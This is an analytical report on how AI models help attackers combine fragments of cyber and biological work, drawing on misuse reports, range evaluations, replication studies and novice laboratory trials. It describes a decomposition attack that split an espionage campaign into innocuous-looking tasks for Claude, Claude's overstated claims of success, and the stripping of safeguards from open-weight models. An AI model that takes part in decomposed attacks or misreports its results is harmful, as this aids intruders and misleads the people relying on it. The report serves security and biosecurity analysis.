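The cycle might take an afternoon, most of it spent thinking. The program could still be wrong. For example, if it files a supermarket bill under travel, the total will match the bank's and every test above will pass.

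### What the tests miss

The confusion of pence and pounds came to light because the programmer knew the right total. When nobody tests the parts together against a known answer, software can fail without any sign. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a similar confusion of units in 1999. A ground program reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds, the unit the interface document required, which is about 4.45 times smaller. No program crashed, and no error message appeared. Small errors built up over the nine-month flight, and the spacecraft arrived too low over Mars.

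Tests also miss cases because there are too many to try. A function that counts the days between two dates in the same century has about 1.3 billion possible pairs of inputs. Even for this simple function, trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take 15 days. Programmers therefore pick the cases they expect to be awkward, such as 29 February, and miss the ones they didn't think of. If the same model writes both the function and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

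Someone who needs a program to do one job once can ignore most of those cases, but still has to worry about differences between the practice copy and the real target. When the security company Irregular tested an OpenAI model, the model found a flaw in a component of a common browser and wrote a working attack on it, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model passed the test without cheating, but the practice copy had one of the browser's protections switched off, so the attack would not have fully worked on an ordinary installation.

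An intruder working on a live target also loses most of the conveniences described above. They can't restore the target to its earlier state after a mistake, or replay a failure fifty times. The system may behave differently on the second attempt because its owners have changed something, possibly in response to the first.

### Not knowing whether the defender has noticed

Intruders can also fail without knowing it, because a program can report that it has reached a server but not whether anyone has noticed the intrusion.

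An exercise published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in August 2026 shows how differently organisations can respond to an intrusion. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that CISA's human testers, working with permission, ran the same exercise against two organisations at the same time and eventually took over both networks. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that monitors an organisation's network.) At one, staff spotted the first malicious file and cut off the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* adds that this stopped the intrusion, and that testing continued only because the exercise then assumed a breach. At the other, nobody responded. Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical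 Infrastructure Orgs* (2026) reports that this organisation learned of the intrusion from CISA afterwards.

The testers at the second organisation were able to check whether anyone had noticed them by reading the security team's email. Few intruders get far enough to do that, and the check can wrongly suggest that nobody has noticed, since a careful security team would discuss an intruder by telephone.

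A defender who cuts off a machine at once also gives the intruder feedback, while one who quietly watches does not. The astronomer Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, described a case of quiet watching in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988). He and his colleagues let an intruder continue, so that everything appeared to him to be working, and recorded what he typed for the better part of a year while they traced him to Germany.

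### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented attempt to join such fragments in a real attack became public in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

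The group had built a software framework that broke each attack into separate technical tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so this was a decomposition attack in the sense used here. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, peaking at several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching for weaknesses to exploiting them.

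The framework also did much of the recombination by tracking each attack's progress, moving it from one phase to the next and collecting results from many separate sessions. Its tools were mostly open-source security programs that anyone can download, and the group's own programming went mainly into connecting them. This is roughly what Baldwin and Clark would predict for a field where other people have already settled the interfaces, where the parts are cheap and the effort goes into joining them.

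### How cheap the validation was

Claude often overstated what it had achieved. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The group therefore had to validate every result, and Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The size of the obstacle depends on how much work each check takes.

Some of the checks must have taken very little effort. Trying a login once shows within seconds whether it works, with hardly any false passes. Checking whether a document is an important discovery takes longer, because somebody has to know what is already public.

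In one of Anthropic's worked examples, the AI spends one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. In another, the AI spends two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the review takes five to twenty minutes. In both examples, even the longest review takes only a sixth as long as the shortest AI run. However, these times cover reading and approving, and Anthropic does not say how often Claude's claims were false or how long the group took to find out.

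Trying a login on a live system can alert its owner, so a false claim from the model may expose the intruder as well as waste time. Validation also covers only what the model reports, so if Claude overlooked something valuable, nobody was prompted to check for it. Overall, validation seems to have been quick compared with physical work, where a single check can take weeks, but riskier than the same check on a programmer's own machine.

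### Doubts about the campaign

Some outside experts were unimpressed by Anthropic's announcement. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, also suggested that the model's false claims might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one security researcher who dismissed the announcement as a marketing stunt and another who asked why the models would work so much better for the attackers than for everyone else. But heise also reports a consensus that AI tools can make hacking considerably easier and faster.

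The complaint about missing indicators is fair, because without them nobody outside can confirm the 80 to 90% figure. The low success rate is harder to interpret. Stoll's intruder, a person working by hand, tried about 450 computers and got into some 30 of them. Those numbers count computers rather than organisations, so they aren't directly comparable, but intruders have always failed in most of their attempts. When each attempt takes little effort, a handful of successes in 30 attempts may be enough.

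A better reason for caution is the effort needed to join the fragments. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, called the campaign the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but CyberScoop reports that he meant this in a relative sense, and that the group had put significant human and technical resources into its framework. In 2025, then, building something that could join the fragments still took skilled engineers. But a framework is a program, so other people can copy it once somebody has built it.

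### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's later evidence suggests that they did. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

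After the researchers removed technical skill from the score, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remainder, accounting for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of different techniques an account used was no higher, at 0.27. The model's task mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move around inside a network they had already entered scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

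Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, meaning how an attacker chains the model's actions together into an operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than skill does. Their main evidence is one striking case, the 2025 espionage group, which scored the maximum of 100 while using 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The finding that orchestration matters most is less firm than the finding that skill matters little. The catalogue has no entries for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't measure it across all 832 accounts as they did skill. The score also includes the model's contribution, so attackers who hand more work to the model will tend to score higher simply because of how the score is defined.

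The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, which may partly reflect better detection. Most of the activity still came early in an attack, with 69% of the accounts using Claude to develop tools and only 6.5% using it to move around inside a network. This could be because models are most useful where an attacker can test things privately, or because Anthropic tended to ban people before they got any further, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

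### From one framework to many

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It finds that the 2025 group's way of working had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of the cyber cases, the AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just giving advice. Anyone can now download public frameworks that provide much of the same tooling.

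Several of the cases show attackers testing and repairing their software much as the bank-statement programmer did:

- A group in China, two of whose members were undergraduates, had AI agents write attack code, try it on laboratory copies of the target products and revise it until it worked. One of its workflows turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.
- A Russian-speaking criminal had agents' findings re-tested before they went into a report. He also repeated one successful method, slightly adapted each time, against about thirty AI companies in four days.
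- An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had agents monitor whether security products recognised its software, and rework it when they did.

The espionage group had partly solved the problem that an intruder can fail without knowing it. Security products are themselves software, so an attacker can get copies and test against them in private. These tests address automatic detection, but they can't show whether a person has become suspicious.

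The criminal said he wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but he failed to get it by more than a dozen routes. Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases and that they aren't typical. It can report only on its own users, and only on those it catches. It can't compare an attack with the same attack done without AI, so its statements about uplift are judgements rather than measurements. Anthropic also sells Claude, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias its account, since the cases make the model look powerful but also show that its safeguards failed.

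Evidence from outside the company has started to arrive. In late September 2026, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the centre found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise have lacked. AI let attackers combine and try existing parts faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost.

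### What current models can do on their own

The attackers in these cases used models less capable than the best available at the time. Tests of the strongest models suggest that joining software parts is getting even easier.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It assessed finding software flaws separately from building exploits that use them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks of exploit building and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. It could not tell how large the advance was in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. The model found one minor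 flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software.

The model raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's greater skill at building attacks, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real. The model could therefore check its own findings more reliably, and people spent less time sorting true reports from false ones.

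The AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice, to test whether models can join many steps into a whole attack. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the institute estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. (A model that completed each step 96% of the time would finish all 32 about as often.) The network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

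The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs, at 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

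The test had substantial limits, starting with the institute's decision to switch off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, with automated protection but no security team, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore can't show whether a model would escape notice on a live network. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Some evidence also suggests that such skills carry over from practice to real systems. Martin notes that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

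For decomposition attacks, it matters more whether the model knows the goal. On Zero Energy it did, so it could plan the attack, notice when two parts clashed and fix the join itself. Someone who splits up a goal to hide it from a model loses that model's help with this work, and has to join the parts themselves or find something else that will. The 2025 group wrote a framework to do the joining. Another option is a model whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards the user can remove. Such models are weaker, but the AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks they trailed the best closed models by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It made that comparison before the jump that came with Mythos Preview, and warned that the comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the newer closed ones.

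## How laboratory steps fail without showing it

When two pieces of software clash, the person joining them can run the program and see what happens, even without a model's help. Laboratory work allows few such checks. A tube of clear liquid looks the same whether or not the step that produced it worked, and someone who can't tell whether it worked will carry on to the next step.

In the brewing example, the hidden fault was contamination too small to see. Laboratory work can have many other hidden faults. Cancer research on cultured cells and mice has good examples, because several large teams have recorded what went wrong when they tried to repeat published work.

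### Products nobody can see

Most of what biologists make is too small to see, so they rely on a substitute such as a dye or a glow, which can mislead them. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat a drug experiment on mice. The team used cancer cells altered to glow, to follow the disease in living animals and start treatment once the glow reached a set level. The cells glowed strongly before injection, and the mice then became ill, but no glow appeared. The team had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to work out new timings before it could test the drug.

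A test can also destroy the sample it tests, and the result then applies to the remaining samples only if they are all alike. The usual way of counting cultured cells kills them. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), researchers therefore filled four plates with cells and used up one at the start to estimate how many cells the other three contained. They then had to wait three days for the drug to act before they could measure its effect.

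### Batches and unrecorded conditions

Unlike copies of a program, tubes of cells from the same batch can differ. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* compared breast cancer cells that two laboratories had obtained from one supplier's batch. One laboratory's cells grew in clumps and multiplied when given oestrogen, while the other's grew flat and hardly responded. A single person made all the comparisons in one laboratory, so differences in technique can't explain the result. Routine tests of the cell line's identity did not reveal the difference.

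Niepel's team found that how people handled and counted the cells mattered more than differences between stocks of the same cells, which the team had expected to matter a great deal.

Laboratory results can depend on handling conditions that people rarely think to write down. The team's instructions say to leave freshly filled plates on a bench for 20 minutes, away from draughts, before putting them in the incubator, because vibrating shelves can spread the cells unevenly. Liquid also evaporates faster from the edges of a plate than from the middle, and some batches of plates give patchy growth even when they come from a single well-regarded supplier. A researcher who didn't know this could follow a shorter set of instructions perfectly and still get a wrong result.

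### Late faults, and several at once

Unevenly spread cells may go unnoticed until the final count, four days after someone put the plate on the shelf. By then the researcher may also suspect the drug, the liquid the cells grow in or the count itself. Problems can take much longer to show in animals. In another experiment that Errington and colleagues describe, the mice never developed the tumours that a later step required, and the team had to change the source of the cells, the timing and the technique before continuing.

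Finding the fault is harder still when there are two. Suppose a cake comes out flat because the baking powder is stale and the oven runs cold. The baker buys new powder, gets another flat cake and wrongly concludes that the old powder was fine. Changing one thing at a time works well when only one thing is wrong, but when there are two faults, fixing one may make no visible difference. There are also more possibilities to check, since a process with ten steps has 45 possible pairs of faulty steps, compared with ten possible single ones.

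In Niepel's study, professionals at five American research centres measured how strongly eight drugs affected the same type of breast cell. The centres had identical cells, drugs and growth supplements, and the same detailed protocol. But their first estimates of the dose needed to slow the cells' growth by a given amount differed by up to 200-fold.

The researchers compared the centres to find the causes, but they found that "most examples of irreproducibility are themselves irreproducible", because an odd result often went away when somebody tried to track it down. One centre then had to study the whole procedure systematically. It turned out that another centre had measured a molecule that carries energy in cells instead of counting the cells under a microscope. The two methods agreed almost exactly for one drug but differed by 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1 for another, so anybody who had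 tried the energy test on the first drug alone would have had good reason to trust it. At a third centre, the software that counted cells in photographs had included dead ones.

The five centres were not unusually careless. *Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement* examined two drugs that a different project had tested at two sites with identical protocols. The correlations between the two sites' results were only 0.57 for one drug and 0.39 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

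These faults could be fixed. Two years later, a newly hired technician with no experience of such tests followed the improved protocol, with machines doing much of the dispensing and washing, and got results as consistent as those of the experienced staff. Once somebody has found the hidden conditions and written them down, other people can repeat the work. Physical work therefore seems more like software than the 200-fold figure suggests, though it took a well-funded consortium to achieve this for one kind of test.

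### What a control does

Laboratories' standard defence against silent failure is a control, a sample whose result the researcher knows in advance. Suppose a baker tests flour for gluten with a paper strip that changes colour when gluten is present. If the strip stays white, either the flour contains no gluten or the strip is too old to work, and without a control the baker can't tell which.

So the baker dips a second strip into ordinary wheat flour as a positive control, and a third into clean water as a negative control. The second strip should change colour and the third should not. If the second strip also stays white, the strips don't work and the baker can't rely on the first result. Strips that don't work pass every sack of flour, good or bad, so their false pass rate is 100%, and without the positive control the baker would not have noticed.

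The baker has now used three strips to test one sack. That is easy with flour, but much harder if each test takes a week or uses an animal. A control also requires a sample of known quality. A baker can buy one in any shop, but someone making a thing for the first time may not have one. And a control covers only the steps it goes through, so the wheat-flour strip can't show whether the bread later picked up gluten from a shared mixer. To check that, the baker would have to bake a control loaf. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making a large drug-response study reproducible adds about 20% to its total cost.

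People can also misuse controls. Neves and Amaral (2020), in *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria*, distinguish negative results from results that can't be interpreted because the method failed. Researchers easily confuse the two when they dislike a result, since something odd happens in almost every experiment. If they decide only afterwards what counts as a satisfactory control, each extra control gives them another excuse to discard the experiment. Neves and Amaral recommend setting the criteria beforehand.

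Setting standards for valid experiments proved difficult on a large scale in the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which published *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* in July 2026. The project asked laboratories to set their own standards, and many chose ones so strict that they failed to meet them. A committee that judged each experiment without seeing its results worked better. Trained researchers had completed and submitted 143 experiments, and the committee rejected 53 of them for reasons that included departures from the plan, samples that were too small and poor records.

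### Following a published method

A scientific paper normally describes its experimental methods, so attempts to repeat the experiments test how much a skilled stranger can do from written instructions. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat key experiments from 53 prominent papers. For each paper, the team drafted a plan, asked the original authors for help and had other experts review the plan before laboratory work began.

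| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Chosen for repetition | 193 |
| Described fully enough to repeat from the paper alone | 0 |
| Original authors very or extremely helpful | 79 |
| Plan accepted after expert review | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Plan worked without changes | 25 |
| Finished | 50 |

For 17 experiments, the team needed only a few clarifications, such as a product's catalogue number. For ten, it needed what it called extreme clarifications, because the paper left out details such as how many cells the researchers had injected or on which days they took measurements. Some authors sent everything the team asked for and more. Another replied to a request for details that "a standard procedure was used". For 61 experiments, the authors gave no help or never answered.

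Once work began, 51 of the 76 plans needed changes, and the team was able to make all of them in only 21 of those plans. In one case, the team obtained new cells and other materials and followed the original authors' suggestions, but still could not get enough cells to take up a gene that the rest of the experiment depended on. The team gave up without testing the original claim. On average, a completed study took 197 weeks from the choice of paper to publication, including 90 weeks from the start of the experiments to delivery of the final data.

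The drop from 193 experiments to 50 overstates the technical difficulty, because the project also faced delays and rising costs, and abandoned some workable experiments to pay for others. The changes made at the bench are more informative. Although the plans had already been through expert review, often with the original authors' advice and materials, two-thirds of those the team tried still needed changes, and 25 worked unchanged.

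*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the 50 finished experiments. The team could judge 112 effects by five different tests, and 46% of them passed at least three. Where the original paper had reported an effect, the typical effect was 85% smaller in the repeat. If all the original results had been accurate, about 87% of these repeats should have found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but only 43% did.

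The Brazilian project repeated simpler experiments, taken from randomly selected Brazilian papers and using three common laboratory methods. It also tested the written record more strictly, because its teams filled any gaps in the instructions themselves, without using information from the original authors. As a result, laboratories repeating the same experiment ended up with different protocols. Across 90 valid repeats of 45 experiments, between 20% and 44% of the experiments held up, depending on the measure. Teams departed from the plan in 95% of the repeats, most often because of problems with the experiment itself, such as cells that wouldn't grow under the published conditions. The project cost about $208,000, according to an interview with the team in eLife's *Reproducibility*.

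In a survey reported in *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, 82% of the 880 respondents who had tried to repeat another team's published study had failed at least once. Of the 874 who had tried to repeat their own work, 43% had failed at least once.

### From repeating one paper to joining several sources

Each experiment in these replication projects came from a single paper, whose steps had presumably worked together at least once. Someone who collects ten steps from ten places has no such assurance. Some steps may be faulty, and steps that work separately may fail when combined. The replication teams also had trained staff, proper equipment and no need for secrecy. An amateur who tried to combine laboratory fragments would therefore probably do worse than they did.

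Other differences point the opposite way. A replication team has to follow the original method, while someone who only wants a working result can change anything. The Brazilian researchers call their approach "one-shot" because they fixed the method in advance, and they think such projects probably underestimate how much is repeatable. In a "best-shot" attempt, a laboratory keeps adjusting until the experiment works. A patient person joining fragments would be making this second kind of attempt.

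The original finding may also have been false, in which case no amount of skill could reproduce it. In the Brazilian project, repeats of the same experiment agreed with one another somewhat better than they agreed with the original, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the published results. Psychology has replication failures too, although its experiments seldom depend on keeping cells alive. Errington and colleagues cite a review of 307 psychology replications in which 64% found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. So laboratory work can't explain all of the gap between the 43% in cancer biology and 100%. A procedure that thousands of people have confirmed, such as brewing, should be far easier to repeat than a new discovery.

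The share of results that held up is therefore a poor guide to recombination. The figures on methods are better, because a method can be incomplete whether or not the finding is true. They show that written steps usually leave something out, that experts reading those steps don't notice everything that is missing, and that people often discover the rest only by doing the work. These projects didn't test how much an AI model could fill in.

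### Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also made the best-known attempt by a private group to produce biological weapons. How that attempt failed is still hard to explain. The biological programme started in 1990, but Japanese investigators paid less attention to it because it appeared to have harmed nobody. Much of what outsiders know comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

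The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria.

In 1990 the cult produced about 450 tonnes, by Danzig and colleagues' estimate, of a liquid that it believed contained a deadly toxin. Mice exposed to the liquid showed no ill effects. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but didn't become ill. The cult sprayed the liquid from trucks at several sites anyway. The spraying seems to have harmed nobody, and the authorities noticed nothing.

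The cult turned to anthrax in 1992 and began large-scale production the following year, again without evidence that its material could cause disease. Several members accidentally inhaled it and reported no symptoms. When the group released it from a building in a residential area, neighbours complained about the smell. Police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

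This failure was visible, unlike the brewer's dirty tubing. The mice and the cult's members stayed healthy, and both of these crude checks indicated that the material didn't work, but the cult disregarded them. Because they tested only the finished product, they could not show which step was at fault. The group may never have had a dangerous organism, or it may have had one and failed to grow it, or grown it and then ruined it. Its methods of spreading the material were also poor. Bleek thinks the first explanation is the most likely for both agents, but he still calls the causes somewhat ambiguous, even though he was writing more than fifteen years after the events and the makers were available for interview.

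He also describes the failure as overdetermined, meaning that any one of several faults would have been enough to cause it. If the cult had corrected one mistake, another would have produced a failure that looked just the same. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided instead that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### Hard biology or a careless group

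One reading of the Aum Shinrikyo case is that biological weapons are much harder to make than people had assumed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that the cult failed despite impressive resources and strong motivation, and that obtaining a dangerous organism and spreading it are both major obstacles. Danzig attributed some of the difficulty to tacit knowledge. At the launch of his report, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

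Bleek thinks the cult's own bungling explains its troubles about as well as the difficulty of the work does. Its members had short attention spans, gave technical problems little thought, and were drawn to science-fiction weapons such as earthquake machines. Rosenau partly agrees, arguing that a paranoid and sometimes violent cult is a bad place for sound scientific judgement.

The cult sprayed a liquid that hadn't harmed a mouse, a decision that is hard to blame on the difficulty of biology. A more careful group would have stopped there, but it would then have had to find the fault among several possibilities, with few quick ways to tell them apart. Professional laboratories working with harmless materials also lose months to this problem. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because the cult also made a working chemical weapon.

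One unusual group can't show how much each explanation contributes. Better-run groups would also struggle if the work itself was the main obstacle, but they might not if it was the bungling. Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept, and notes that repeated failure did not deter this one. He therefore advises governments to treat a failed attack as a possible warning of a more successful one.

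## Laboratory trials and the dispute over hands-on skill

Researchers can put beginners in a laboratory with harmless materials, give half of them an AI model and count how many succeed. Two teams have published trials of this kind, and their results bear on an older dispute about tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. One side thinks the lack of it is a main reason so few groups have made biological weapons. The other thinks that people, and now AI models, can write much of it down.

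### What practice teaches

A bread recipe may say to knead the dough until it is ready. An experienced baker can feel when that is, while a beginner has to guess and finds out only once the bread is baked. The baker has learned how to move their hands, but also a very good way to check the dough, since feeling it is free and takes a second.

Biologists have checks like this too. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher, describes scientists who say that their cells look happy. They can see it at a glance but would struggle to explain what they are looking at. People often don't know that they have this kind of knowledge.

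The dispute about skill overlaps with the question of checks. Only practice will help a beginner who mainly lacks the baker's movements, but if the beginner mainly lacks the baker's judgement, a better instrument or a model that can look at a photograph might substitute for it.

People also call knowledge tacit when somebody could put it into words but hasn't. The advice to let freshly filled plates stand on a bench for 20 minutes was tacit in this sense until Niepel's team published it.

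### The argument from state programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that people have announced the end of the skill barrier with every new technology since the 1980s and have been wrong each time. Her best evidence is a Soviet anthrax weapon that one institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory's staff had detailed instructions and samples, but they couldn't make the weapon until the designers worked beside them. Production took five years, much of it spent adapting the process to the factory's equipment, people and local conditions, and the result differed from the original design.

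This is a strong case because the conditions were favourable. The instructions came from one source, whose authors had made them work, and the professionals following them could ask for help.

She also argues that a single person can't hold all the knowledge a programme needs. Some of it belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation works. The stages must also fit together, and a product that survived one stage may spoil in the next. Covert programmes find this especially hard (in this report's terms, their parts are less composable) because secrecy hinders learning and export controls force them to buy from suppliers whose equipment may be incompatible.

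In the Hear This Idea interview, she adds that leading Soviet virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work at a new institute, even with training from another institute. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades. She once asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and by the end he had changed his mind.

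The comparison is the weak point of this argument. The Soviet and American programmes were trying to make weapons for armies, so the time they took is weak evidence of how long a small group willing to settle for much less would need. They also had no AI model to consult when something went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a person without the relevant skills can't judge whether a model's advice is right, and that even an expert has to test it in the laboratory. Trials can examine this claim about checking a model's advice.

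### The argument that the barrier is overrated

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. From this case and earlier efforts to document work with viruses, they list what makes technical projects succeed, and argue that a language model can describe every item in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate.

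The Norwegian's success refutes the strongest version of the opposing view, that skill is an absolute barrier. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and it comes from chemistry. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks biological work is so unpredictable largely because the material is alive. The conversations with the models have a different limitation. They show what a person could obtain from a model, but nobody carried out the instructions.

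In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment might need. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity experts may be relying too much on the inexperience of potential attackers.

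The two sides disagree partly because one is describing a weapons factory and the other a much smaller effort. They also disagree about how far a beginner can get with good written advice, which is easier to settle.

### 153 beginners, eight weeks

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, made the largest attempt to settle the dispute in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

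Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the usual misuse classifiers, so safeguards had little chance to affect the result.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production with a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. The main measure was how many people finished the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

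This surprised people. In a survey before the trial, subject experts and forecasters with good track records had predicted 27% with models and 12% without. The organisers had been even more optimistic when they calculated how many participants they needed.

| Task | Internet only: assumed in planning | Internet only: finished | With models: assumed in planning | With models: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
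| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 59% | 18% | 86% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 19% | 7% | 40% | 5% |

The shortfall came entirely from cloning and virus production. Cell culture went at least as well as planned, and more than half of the beginners without models managed it in eight weeks. People often say that cell culture depends on skills learned from a mentor, such as keeping everything sterile and judging the health of cells by eye. The result counts against the view that trained hands and eyes are the main barrier, at least for basic techniques.

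The models seem to have helped somewhat. The model group did better in four of the five tasks and finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group completed cell culture, compared with 62% of the internet group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at every step except the last one in cloning.

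That last figure, 21 out of 22, is less decisive than it sounds because the 21 results are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later steps.

The main result is also imprecise because only nine people finished. The models group's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The forecasters had expected a ratio of 2.25, which is within this range. They were badly wrong about how many beginners would finish, but the trial doesn't rule out that models roughly doubled the number. In an analysis designed after the results were in, the team pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

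Participants had to finish cell culture before they could finish virus production, so anyone who completed both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. Nine people across the two groups completed both, compared with about four expected if success in one were unrelated to success in the other. Some participants were evidently better at laboratory work in general. A test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, but how much a person used the models did not.

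### Bad plans and clumsy hands

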